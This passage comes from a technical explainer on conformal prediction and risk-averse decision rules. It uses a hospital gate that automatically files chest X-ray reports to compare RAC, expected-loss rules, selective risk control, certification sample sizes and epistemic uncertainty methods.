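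The proof turns any policy into prediction sets. For each film, the set contains every state in which the policy's action would reach its certificate. The true state is in this set exactly when the action reaches its certificate, which has probability at least 1 − alpha, so the sets are valid prediction sets. Applying the max-min rule to them does at least as well as the original policy, because the original action already reaches the certificate in every state in the set. For the film above, a routine reading reaches 7 if the film is normal or minor, so the set is {normal, minor}. Simeone gives a short version of the proof for a single input, showing that an action's value at risk equals the best worst-case utility it can have over any set with the required coverage.

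The equivalence holds only for sets designed to account for the utilities. For the film with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, the ordinary method produced the set {normal}, so a system following the max-min rule would file a report despite a 15% chance of an urgent finding.

### Risk Averse Calibration

Kiyani and colleagues therefore developed Risk Averse Calibration (RAC), which builds the sets from the utility table. The steps below apply it to the film with probabilities of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06.

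1. For each level of coverage t, find the highest utility that each action reaches with a probability of at least t according to the model, and keep the best action. Filing reaches 10 with probability 0.74, a routine reading reaches 7 with probability 0.94, and an urgent reading reaches 3 with certainty.
2. Choose among these options by adding β times the coverage to the utility, where β is a reward for coverage. If β is 30, the totals are 32.2 for filing, 35.2 for a routine reading and 33.0 for an urgent reading, so the routine reading wins.
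3. Put into the set every state in which the chosen action reaches its utility from step 1. A routine reading yields at least 7 for normal and minor films, so the set is {normal, minor}.
4. Use the calibration cases to find β. Pretend in turn that the new film is normal, minor or urgent. Each time, find the smallest β for which the sets contain the true or pretended state in at least a share 1 − alpha of all n + 1 films.
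5. Keep each pretended state that lies in the new film's set at the β found for it. These states form the final set.
6. Apply the max-min rule to the final set, and report the worst-case utility as the certificate.

A higher β favours more coverage and so more cautious actions. With many calibration cases, the three values of β in step 4 are usually almost the same. If they are all close to 30, RAC treats the four films from the earlier examples as follows:

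| Normal, minor, urgent | Ordinary set and max-min action | RAC set and action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | {normal}: file | {normal}: file |
| 0.74, 0.20, 0.06 | {normal, minor}: routine | {normal, minor}: routine |
| 0.70, 0.15, 0.15 | {normal}: file | All three: urgent |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | All three: urgent | All three: urgent |

RAC sends the third film to an urgent reading because, at this β, giving up coverage on that film would gain less than the coverage is worth. A poor model lowers the certificates but does not break the guarantee.

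The main experiment used a public collection of chest X-rays labelled normal, pneumonia, COVID-19 or lung opacity. The researchers trained an image classifier on 70% of the X-rays, calibrated it on 10% and tested it on 20%. The options were no action, antibiotics, quarantine and additional testing. No action scored 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while additional testing scored 4 and 8. The researchers built the table of scores with the help of an AI system, so the scores do not measure what clinicians or patients value.

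A "best-response" policy calibrates the model's probabilities and picks the action with the highest expected utility. In a comparison with RAC, it had the highest average utility but chose no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. At alpha = 0.02, RAC chose no action for less than 10% of these patients, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. RAC also had higher certificates than three other conformal methods at every alpha tested.

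The size of this improvement depends on the classifier. If a patient either is healthy or has COVID-19, best response chooses no action only when the probability of "healthy" exceeds about 0.57. More than half of the COVID-19 patients evidently received forecasts that favoured no action, so RAC would have fewer errors to correct if the classifier were better at recognising the disease. The utility lost to caution also varies by task. In a test on film recommendations, RAC at alpha = 0.05 cut the worst errors by 75% but lost 15% of the average utility. Kiyani and colleagues suggest plotting these trade-offs for several values of alpha before choosing one, which the hospital's clinical safety officer could do.

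RAC's guarantee is an average over all actions, so it can hold even if filings are unreliable, as long as urgent readings are reliable enough to compensate. Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, require the guarantee to hold separately for each action. Their method, AC-RAC, replaces the single β with one value per action. On the same X-ray data at alpha = 0.05, it was the only method tested that met the target for every action. It chose quarantine for 2.72% of patients, whereas RAC and the other methods never chose it.

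The sets in that experiment contained an average of 3.25 of the four labels for RAC and 3.37 for AC-RAC, so they ruled out less than one diagnosis per film on average. When a set contains all four labels, the max-min action is additional testing. Much of the safety therefore came from sending patients for more tests, and a hospital that wants to reduce its workload would gain little from such a system.

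### Losses outside the set

The max-min rule has a more basic weakness because it ignores utilities for labels outside the prediction set. For the set {normal}, it compares utilities of 10, 7 and 3 and selects filing the report. That comparison would stay the same if the utility of filing an urgent film fell from −100 to −1,000. No RAC decision in the table above would change either. Value at risk ignores how bad the worst alpha fraction of outcomes are, and those outcomes can include a missed collapsed lung.

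Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, replace value at risk with expected loss. They imagine an opponent who chooses the probabilities of the states and must leave at least 1 − alpha inside the set. The most damaging choice puts 1 − alpha on the worst state inside the set and alpha on the worst state outside it. If no state outside is worse, the opponent puts everything on the worst state inside. For a set S and an action a, the worst-case expected loss is therefore

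L(a) = ℓ_in(a) + alpha × max(ℓ_out(a) − ℓ_in(a), 0),

where ℓ_in and ℓ_out are the action's largest losses inside and outside S. The best action is the one with the smallest L(a). When alpha is 0, this reduces to the max-min rule.

The same calculation works with utilities. For the set {normal}, it gives these worst-case averages:

| Action | Worst inside | Worst outside | Alpha = 0.1 | Alpha = 0.01 |
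|---|---|---|---|---|
| File the report | 10 | −100 | −1.0 | 8.9 |
| Routine reading | 7 | −20 | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| Urgent reading | 3 | 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

At alpha = 0.1, the best action is a routine reading, even though the set contains only "normal". The system should file the report only if alpha is below about 0.036. If the utility of filing an urgent film is −1,000, alpha must be below about 0.003, because the hospital needs higher coverage before it can act when a miss is more serious.

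These averages are based on the assumption that each film's set contains the truth with a probability of at least 1 − alpha. Ordinary conformal prediction guarantees this only on average over films. The film with probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 had the ordinary set {normal} at alpha = 0.1, even though the model estimated a 30% chance that the truth lay outside it. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge that the per-film condition is generally unattainable and rely on experiments to show that their rule still helps.

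The researchers also designed a version of RAC for expected loss, called Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction (ROCP). On the X-ray data, with the original utilities converted to losses, ROCP made fewer critical mistakes than RAC but had a slightly higher average loss. When the researchers multiplied the losses from the most serious mismatches by ten, RAC's average loss rose sharply as alpha grew, while ROCP's stayed stable and came close to that of best response. ROCP also almost eliminated critical mistakes.

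A second experiment used photographs from a public driving dataset. An object detector estimated whether anything was close ahead of the car, and whether another vehicle was close on the left or right. The car could keep going, stop, or move left or right. The penalty for a collision was 60. The penalty for stopping was 6 if the road ahead was clear and 2 if it was blocked. The penalty for moving aside was 3, plus 2 if the road ahead was clear.

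With these losses, the max-min rule can choose badly. Suppose the set contains two states, one with the road ahead clear and one with it blocked, and neither has a vehicle on either side. The worst loss in the set is 5 for moving left and 6 for stopping, so the max-min rule moves the car left. But there may be a vehicle on the left that the set omits, which would raise the loss for moving left to 65. At alpha = 0.05, the expected-loss rule gives 5 + 0.05 × 60 = 8 for moving left and 6 for stopping, so the car stops. Under this rule, the car stops whenever alpha is above 1/60.

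In the experiment, ROCP matched or beat every other method in average loss and in worst-case expected loss at all values of alpha. RAC's average loss started to rise once alpha passed about 0.03. Even with ordinary conformal sets, the expected-loss rule did better than the max-min rule from that point on. The test involved choices about still photographs, and closeness was estimated from an object's size and position in the image. The results therefore compare decision rules and do not show that a car would drive safely.

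### When calibrated probabilities serve better

If the hospital has calibrated probabilities and wants the best average result, it should use them directly. For the film with probabilities of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, filing has an expected utility of 8.66 and a routine reading has 6.77. If missing an urgent finding scores −1,000, the expected utility of filing drops to −0.34 and the film goes to a radiologist.

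The best-response policy uses this calculation, and it had the highest average utility in Kiyani and colleagues' experiments despite its failures on COVID-19. A hospital that finds those failures unacceptable may conclude that a score of 0 understates the harm of leaving COVID-19 untreated, and correct the table. Or it may want to limit how often bad outcomes occur, whatever the gains elsewhere, in which case value at risk is closer to what it wants.

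Using the probabilities directly has a drawback, because the probabilities of rare outcomes are hard to calibrate. Suppose that, among films with a forecast of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, 1% actually show a minor finding and 4% an urgent one. Filing then has an expected utility of 5.54 and a routine reading 5.93, but the system relies on the forecast and files the report anyway. An error of three percentage points is enough to change which action is better, and detecting an error that small takes many films with confirmed urgent findings. Conformal coverage does not require calibrated probabilities. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends on how well the hospital has verified the model's small probabilities, and on whether it cares more about average harm or about the frequency of bad outcomes.

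### Empty, oversized and fixed-size sets

A conformal set can be empty. This can't happen with the earlier cut-off of 0.83, because a label then needs a probability of at least 0.17, and at least one of the three labels always has that much. But a more accurate model could lower the cut-off to 0.5, and a label would then need a probability of at least 0.5. The film with probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 would have an empty set, although it is the most uncertain of the four films.

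An empty set is dangerous under the all-members rule. No member fails the test, so software that checks whether every member passes will normally return "true" and admit the action. The max-min rule needs a convention for empty sets, and researchers have chosen opposite ones. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026), which uses a separate set for each action, assigns an empty set the maximum possible utility, so an action with no predicted outcomes would look ideal. Wang and Dobriban allow an infinite loss. A gate should check for an empty set before it applies any rule, and send the film to a radiologist if it finds one. Alternatively, the estimator can always include the most probable label. This can only increase coverage, but a single-member set created by adding a label to an empty one must not count as a sign of confidence.

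Sets can also be too large to use. Gauthier, in the magazine *ERCIM News*, gives the example of a diagnostic tool that lists 15 possible diseases at 99% coverage but only about five at 98%. For the hospital group, a set with all three states rules nothing out, so the max-min rule assigns the film an urgent reading. If 300 of the day's 1,000 films had such sets, they would all go to the top of the worklist and delay readings for the patients who really were urgent. The utility table doesn't include this delay because it treats each film separately.

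One answer is to limit the size of the set and let the coverage vary. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) does this with e-values, which are non-negative random quantities with an average of at most 1. Its e-value is the score of the new case divided by the average score of all n + 1 cases. A label enters the set if its e-value is below 1/α. The method picks the smallest α that keeps the set within the size limit, so each case gets its own value, written α̃.

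Suppose the average calibration score is 0.25 and the hospital allows only one label. The film with probabilities of 0.74, 0.20 and 0.06 has scores of 0.26, 0.80 and 0.94. Excluding "minor" requires an α̃ of about 0.25/0.80, or 0.31. For the film with probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, the required α̃ is about 0.36. Both films get the set {normal}, and only α̃ shows that the evidence for "normal" is weaker in the second film.

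The probability that these sets contain the truth is approximately at least 1 minus the average of α̃, and the approximation is good when α̃ varies little from case to case. To estimate the average, Gauthier and colleagues treat each calibration case in turn as if it were new, compute its α̃ from the others and take the mean. The estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bound can be loose because it relies on Markov's inequality, which uses only the average of the e-value. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) reports that a related method, which does not limit the size of its sets, covered the truth more often than required, and that some of its sets contained all 62 possible labels.

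Fixed-size sets suit a doctor who can order at most three tests, but not a gate with the single-member rule, because a size limit of one would make every film whose top label is "normal" eligible for filing. Such a gate would have to put a threshold on α̃ instead, but the guarantee holds on average over all films, not over those that pass the threshold. Gauthier also describes a version that limits only the average size, so a hospital could plan for an average of three tests per patient and still allow more for a difficult case.

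## Setting the threshold by the error rate among admitted cases

Coverage is an average over all films, but the gate puts patients at risk only when it files their "normal" reports unread. Their risk depends on the error rate among admitted cases, which can be much higher than alpha.

Suppose the hospital group uses the single-member rule at alpha = 0.1. Of the day's 1,000 films, about 100 have sets that omit the true label. If 600 films have the set {normal} and include all 100 of these errors, 16.7% of the filed reports are wrong. Coverage is still 90%, because the other 400 sets all contain the true label. Errors tend to occur in small sets, since a set with all three labels always includes the true one.

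A filed report can be wrong only if its set omits the true label. With r as the admission rate, this gives

P(wrong | filed) = P(wrong and filed) / r ≤ P(set misses) / r ≤ alpha / r.

The fewer films the gate admits, the weaker the limit becomes:

| Admission rate | Alpha = 0.1 | Alpha = 0.01 | Alpha = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16.7% | 1.7% | 0.17% |
| 40% | 25% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 1% |

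Empty sets always miss, which uses up part of alpha, and a well-designed gate never files on them. If e is the share of empty sets, the limit on the error rate among filed cases therefore falls to (alpha − e)/r. With 40 empty sets among the 1,000, it would be 60/600, or 10%. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) proved in *Classification with Reject Option* that for problems with two labels, this formula gives the exact error rate of single-member sets when coverage is exactly 1 − alpha. With three labels it is only an upper limit, because a set such as {normal, minor} can miss too. The hospital can estimate e and r from new films without knowing their true labels. However, coverage from one batch of calibration films may fall slightly below 1 − alpha, which raises the limit.

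### When the misses fall on urgent films

Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 films show an urgent finding and the system misses all 20 patients, giving each film the set {normal}. If every other set contains the correct label, coverage is still 98%, and only 3.3% of the 600 filed reports are wrong.

The ideal remedy would be conditional coverage, which means that for each individual input, the set contains the truth with a probability of at least 1 − alpha. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, note that no method can achieve this exactly from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. No calibration film has exactly the same pixels as the new one, so the calibration films are evidence about it only if similar films tend to have similar labels, which is already an assumption. Without that assumption, any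 label could be the true one, so the method must include each label with a probability of at least 0.9. A method could do that by returning all three labels for a random 90% of films and an empty set for the rest. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) calls such sets degenerate.

The hospital can achieve coverage for broad categories. For group-wise coverage, it computes a separate cut-off for each group it can identify in advance, such as patients over 70 or films from one machine. For label-wise coverage, it computes each label's cut-off using only the calibration films with that label, so the cut-off for "urgent" comes only from urgent films. Each category can have its own alpha.

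This method needs more labelled data. If 2% of films are urgent, 999 calibration cases contain about 20 urgent ones, and the smallest usable alpha for that label is 1/21, or 4.8%. An alpha of 0.01 needs at least 99 urgent films, which means labelling about 5,000 films. With that much data, the hospital can directly limit how often it makes its worst error. If 20 urgent films arrive a day, an average of at most 0.2 a day would have a set without "urgent", so the gate would wrongly file at most one urgent film every five days on average. This limit does not extend to smaller categories, such as urgent films from a new machine.

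### Procedures for choosing the threshold

The hospital can also set its threshold directly from the error rate it will accept. Suppose the gate files a report when the model's probability for "normal" reaches a threshold λ, and the hospital allows at most 1% of filed reports to be wrong.

The most direct method is selective classification with guaranteed risk. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *COIN*, developed a version for answers from language models, which would work like this for the films:

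1. List candidate thresholds from strictest to most lenient before looking at the calibration labels.
2. At each threshold, count the calibration films that the gate would admit and how many of those reports would be wrong.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still have a 5% chance of occurring.
4. Go down the list until an upper limit exceeds 1%, and keep the last threshold that passed.

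With invented counts, the calculation looks like this:

| λ | Admitted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 800 | 2 | 0.25% | 0.78% |
| 0.98 | 1,500 | 8 | 0.53% | 0.96% |
| 0.97 | 2,000 | 14 | 0.70% | 1.09% |

The hospital would choose 0.98. At 0.97 the observed error rate is also below 1%, but the data do not rule out a true rate above 1%. The list should start at a threshold that admits at least 299 calibration films, because with fewer films a threshold fails even with no errors.

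*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice as a series of hypothesis tests. Each test tries to reject the hypothesis that a candidate setting's error rate exceeds the target. The test's p-value, computed from the calibration data, is small when such a good result would be unlikely under that hypothesis. A correction for multiple testing then keeps the probability of approving any bad setting below a chosen level, such as 5%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of settings, so each of 20 candidates must pass at 0.25%. If the hospital instead tests the settings in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, it can test each one at the full 5%. This also justifies the stopping rule in the steps above.

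The hospital may use any setting that passes, even one chosen for having the highest admission rate on the same data. Learn then Test can also control several risks at once, for example wrong reports of any kind at 1% and missed urgent findings at 0.05%.

Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, applied this method to head CT scans at Massachusetts General Hospital. Two thresholds divided the scans into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups. The targets were for at least 95% of the low-risk scans to be free of serious abnormalities and at least 90% of the high-risk scans to have one. The two thresholds produced 8 false alarms, compared with 233 for a single cut-off that also met the 95% target, and left 14% of scans uncertain.

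The calibration labels came from the text of routine radiology reports. The researchers also tested the thresholds on 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had labelled carefully. On these scans, the low-risk group missed its target: only 87% to 94% were truly negative, depending on how the researchers converted the model's output into a probability. They attribute the shortfall to abnormalities that the routine labels had missed. The chest X-ray gate would have the same problem if the hospital certified it against routine reports, because a finding that both the radiologist and the model missed would count as a correct "normal".

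Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to other losses. The loss must lie between 0 and 1 and must never rise as the threshold gets stricter. Here it could be 1 when the gate files a wrong report and 0 otherwise. The hospital then picks the most lenient λ for which

(wrong filings among n calibration films + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

With 9,999 calibration films and a target of 0.4%, the threshold may allow up to 39 wrong filings. The target limits wrong filings as a share of all films. The error rate among admitted cases is that share divided by the admission rate, so if the gate admits 40% of films, 0.4% of all films becomes 1% of filed reports.

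The method cannot control the error rate among admitted cases directly, because a stricter threshold can raise that rate. If the gate admits 100 films with one error and a stricter threshold removes 50 correct ones, the rate rises from 1% to 2%. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that when a stricter threshold can increase the loss, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target.

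*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a weaker guarantee for stable thresholds, that is, thresholds that barely move when one calibration case is removed or added. The less stable the threshold, the more the guarantee allows the average loss to exceed its target. This excess should be small for models that rank their cases well. But *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the excess has to be divided by the admission rate to find its effect on the error rate among admitted cases. At an admission rate of 10%, an excess of 0.1 percentage points in the average loss could add 1 percentage point to that error rate.

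Conformal selection, which Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès described in 2023, chooses which films to admit from a whole batch at once. For each new film, the hospital counts the calibration films that are not normal but have at least as high a probability for "normal" as the new film, adds 1 and divides by n + 1. The result is a p-value for the hypothesis that the new film is not normal. The hospital then uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to find the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most the target times k, divided by the batch size, and admits the k films with the smallest p-values.

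With a batch of 1,000 films and a target of 1%, admitting 400 films requires p-values of at most 0.004. Admitting only 100 requires p-values of at most 0.001, so the cut-off is stricter on days with fewer clear cases. The method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong reports among those the gate files from a batch. *COIN* reports retaining more correct answers than a method based on conformal selection, which also has to compare every new case with the whole calibration set.

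| Method | Quantity controlled | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective classification with guaranteed risk | Error rate among admitted cases | Independent cases from one distribution | High probability |
| Learn then Test | One or more chosen error rates | Independent cases from one distribution | High probability |
| Conformal risk control | Wrong admissions as a share of all cases | Exchangeability, and a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter | On average |
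| Conformal selection | Expected share of errors among the cases admitted from a batch | Exchangeability | On average |

A guarantee that holds on average across calibration samples allows some samples to produce an unsafe threshold if others produce safer ones. The hospital draws one sample and may use the resulting threshold for a year. A high-probability guarantee suits the hospital better because it limits the chance that this threshold is unsafe.

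### How many cases certification takes

A target of 1% would be lax for reports that no radiologist reads. Suppose the hospital wants to show that at most 0.1% of filed reports are wrong. If the true rate were 0.1%, the probability of seeing no errors in m independent admitted cases would be 0.999ᵐ. This falls below 5% at m = 2,995, so zero errors in 2,995 cases give a 95% upper confidence limit of 0.1% on the error rate. If one case were wrong, the hospital would need about 4,740 cases to get the same limit.

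Only admitted cases count toward the error rate, so at an admission rate of 40% the hospital has to label about 7,500 films to obtain 2,995 admitted ones. At 7.8%, the share of all exams that ChestLink could report in the Danish study, it would have to label about 38,000. Repeated films of the same patient are not independent, so they add less evidence than the same number of films from different patients.

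Even a gate with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of passing this test, which requires 2,995 cases without an error. The hospital should therefore plan for a larger sample that allows a few errors. If the gate files 400 reports a day, a certified rate of 0.1% still allows about 150 wrong reports a year. Showing that at most 0.01% of filed reports miss an urgent finding would take about 30,000 admitted cases without such a miss.

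These calculations assume that the hospital fixed the threshold before looking at the data. If it tries 20 thresholds on the same films and reports the best, it has had up to 20 chances to get a good result by luck. Wang, Ye and colleagues constructed an exact counterexample to the guarantee claimed for a published rule. The rule picks the most lenient threshold whose calibration errors look acceptable, with a small safety margin. With 25 calibration cases and a target of 20%, its error rate among admitted cases was 20.8%.

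The new method uses separate data to choose candidate thresholds, certify a safe starting point, adjust the threshold and test the result. This protection reduced the number of answers admitted. On a set of common-sense questions, again with a target error rate of 20%, one language model answered 77.5% of questions under the new method and got 7.8% of those answers wrong. Under the uncorrected rule, it answered almost every question with an error rate of 16.0%, which was still within the target. Versions of Learn then Test admitted more answers than the new method in 51 of 60 comparisons, so that older method remains a sensible default.

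### Coverage and errors in an automated system

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how far coverage can diverge from the error rate among automated cases. Three language models debated multiple-choice questions over four rounds and gave a probability for each answer. After each round, the system averaged these probabilities and built a conformal set. It answered as soon as a set contained only one answer, and passed the question to a person if none did. The tests covered eight subjects from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, plus two other collections of questions, including LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning.

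At alpha = 0.05, measured coverage was between 93.0% and 97.6%. The error rate among automated answers ranged from 3.2% to 10.8%:

| Questions | Coverage in last round | Share automated | Errors among automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 95.6% | 78.8% | 3.2% |
| Mathematics | 94.5% | 98.2% | 5.4% |
| Health | 95.6% | 34.2% | 7.0% |
| Law | 96.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% |
| LogiQA | 96.2% | 25.7% | 10.8% |

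Law had the highest coverage in this table and nearly the highest error rate. Its sets contained almost seven of the ten possible answers on average, so they usually included the right one. The few sets with only one answer were less reliable. The error rates exclude questions that the system answered only in the last round, so the rate for law is based on about 30 answers, three of them wrong. With so few answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 24%.

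The researchers say that coverage does not guarantee the accuracy of single-member sets. Their coverage guarantee also applies only to a round chosen in advance, but the system stopped at the first round that produced a single answer.

Lowering alpha also lowered r, the share of questions the system automated. At alpha = 0.01, it automated no law questions and only 2.4% of health questions. The models were confidently wrong on a few calibration questions, which pushed the cut-off so high that most prediction sets contained nearly every answer. Because r falls with alpha, lowering alpha improves the bound alpha/r less than it would if r stayed fixed.

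Simpler rules performed about as well. In 586 cases, all three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. The conformal sets from the last round had more than one member in 81.9% of these cases, so the system would have sent them to a person. A rule that required an average probability of at least 0.95 caught 79.4% of them, and it held back fewer of the cases in which the models agreed on the right answer (26.8% against 31.9%). For a gate that only has to file or hold back, a probability threshold with a certified error rate may be enough. The conformal set is more useful after escalation, because it lists the answers that remain plausible.

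### Differences between groups

The system automated 98.2% of mathematics questions and 6.2% of law questions under the same alpha, even though the researchers calibrated each subject separately. A single threshold for all patients can produce similar differences in a hospital. Suppose the gate files 500 reports for patients under 60, of which one is wrong, and 100 for older patients, of which five are wrong. The error rate is 1% overall, but 0.2% for the younger patients and 5% for the older ones. The older patients may also wait longer, because the gate holds back more of their films.

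Kaur and colleagues found that how often conformal sets miss the correct label varies with the classifier's confidence and with how far the classifier departs from the best possible one. Their method adjusts the sets using that confidence and a "trust score" that estimates the departure. On several image datasets, it generally improved coverage for individual labels and for demographic groups. Better coverage does not certify the error rate among admitted cases in any group. To certify a limit of 0.1%, the hospital has to test each group separately, and it again needs 2,995 admitted cases without an error from each one. If a group is too small, the hospital can leave its films with radiologists until it has enough data.

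Equal error rates across patient groups would not make the burden equal, because the hospital could meet the 0.1% limit for older patients by filing almost none of their reports. It should therefore publish each group's admission rate next to its error rate.

### Learning when to abstain

Newer methods train the system to decide which cases to admit. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) uses reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) to set the conformal thresholds. In tests with language and image models, the method met its 90% coverage target and improved accuracy by up to 3.2%, but this target is still an average over all cases. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025), which is designed to produce more single-member sets, also guarantees only overall coverage. It can raise the admission rate, which lowers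 the bound alpha/r, but the extra cases it admits may be harder than the rest.

*Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) trains the abstention rule together with the predictions, for problems with numerical answers. As an extension, it proposes a conformal step calibrated only on accepted cases. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) already works in two stages. One threshold decides which cases to accept, and then another sets the size of the prediction sets for those cases. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) covers the choice of both thresholds with a single guarantee and accounts for the penalty for abstaining.

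The hospital can use a learned rule without trusting the way it was trained. It freezes the rule, applies it to films not used in training, and computes the Clopper–Pearson limit from the errors among the films the rule admits. If the rule keeps learning afterwards, the limit no longer applies.

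## Using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar cases

A certified error rate applies only to films like the ones the hospital tested. A model can still give a film from a new X-ray machine a probability of 0.97 for "normal", which passes a gate that requires 0.95. Epistemic uncertainty estimates can catch some of these cases because they use other signals, such as whether several models agree or how far a film lies from the training data.

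### How the estimates are computed

An ensemble is a group of models that developers train on the same data from different random starting points. The models tend to agree when the training data determine the answer and can disagree when they don't, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used ten models in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods. Training the ten on a large image collection took about 25 hours, compared with 3 hours for a single model.

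Dropout sampling uses one network to imitate an ensemble. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's internal units during training, and normally stops when training ends. Dropout sampling continues it after training, running the same film through the network many times (100 in the benchmark) with different units off each time, and measures how much the outputs vary.

Distance methods use a network's features, the list of numbers it computes from an image before classifying it. One method learns where the features of each class usually lie and treats a film as unfamiliar if its features lie elsewhere. This fails if the network gives an unfamiliar film the same features as a training film. Spectral normalisation, a constraint on the network's weights, makes that less likely by keeping distances between features roughly in line with distances between images. The spectral-normalised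 neural Gaussian process (SNGP) combines this constraint with a final layer that can assign higher uncertainty to films far from the training data.

Evidential methods train one network to output an amount of evidence for each label. Each label k gets a value αₖ of at least 1, where 1 means no evidence. The label's probability is αₖ divided by the sum of all the values, and the epistemic uncertainty, called vacuity, is the number of labels divided by that sum. A film with the values 1, 1 and 1 has a probability of one third for each label and a vacuity of 1. A film with 20, 20 and 20 has the same probabilities but a vacuity of 3/60, or 0.05, because the network output plenty of conflicting evidence.

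### Splitting the uncertainty in two

The standard way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of label k. Entropy is 0 when one label is certain and 1 bit when two labels are equally likely. For M models with forecasts p₁, …, p_M and an average forecast p̄,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + (1/M) Σ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄).

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual models, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The second term is the disagreement between the models, which represents epistemic uncertainty. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each forecast is from the average.

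Suppose four models estimate the probability that a film is normal, and the only alternative is a minor finding:

| Forecasts for "normal" | Total entropy | Average entropy of each model | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first two rows both have an average forecast of 0.5, so the hospital's utility table gives them the same expected utilities, 7 for filing the report and 7.5 for a routine reading. When all four models give 0.5, they all predict that about half of such films are normal. If that is right, the gate can compare the expected utilities as usual and choose the routine reading.

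When two models give 0.99 and two give 0.01, at least two of them are badly wrong about this film, so it may be better to find out which pair is right than to act on the average of 0.5. If a specialist or an earlier film settled the question, the hospital could file the report for a normal film (10) and order a routine reading otherwise (8). With both answers equally likely, that averages 9, a gain of up to 1.5 points over acting on the average. When all four models give 0.5, an earlier film could still help, but a specialist is less likely to, because the image itself may be ambiguous.

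The last row is the dangerous one for a gate because four models that all give 0.99 show almost no uncertainty of either kind, whether they are right or wrong.

### How well the estimates work

Hofman and colleagues trained classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and tested whether each method of estimating epistemic uncertainty gave higher values to images from outside the collection. "Near" images showed objects that resembled the training categories but belonged to none of them. "Far" images came from collections of textures and of plants and animals. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

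| Method | Near images | Far images |
|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Same ensemble, different measure of spread | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Evidential network | 0.735 | 0.743 |

The ensemble clearly beat the single network on far images but barely on near ones. Dropout sampling gave no improvement. The method in the fourth row reuses the ensemble's ten trained networks. It takes the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives each label and measures how much the entropy could vary within those limits. Diversity among the models also matters, since an ensemble whose networks shared everything except the last layer scored 0.50 on a smaller image collection.

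The ensemble was also only slightly better at catching ordinary mistakes on familiar images. Hofman and colleagues set aside the images each method was most uncertain about and averaged its accuracy on the rest over all possible rejection rates. The single network scored 0.927 and the ensemble 0.935. A hospital whose films all come from familiar machines may therefore gain little from training ten models.

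Detecting unfamiliar images tests epistemic uncertainty estimates only indirectly, because nobody knows the correct epistemic uncertainty of a photograph. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built data for which the correct value can be calculated. They took the inputs from 13 real datasets and used a known random process to generate the numbers to be predicted. They then compared how 17 methods ranked cases by uncertainty with the true ranking. The rank correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. A version of SNGP was among the two best methods, although SNGP did worse than a single ordinary network on ImageNet. The hospital therefore has to compare methods on its own films rather than rely on someone else's ranking.

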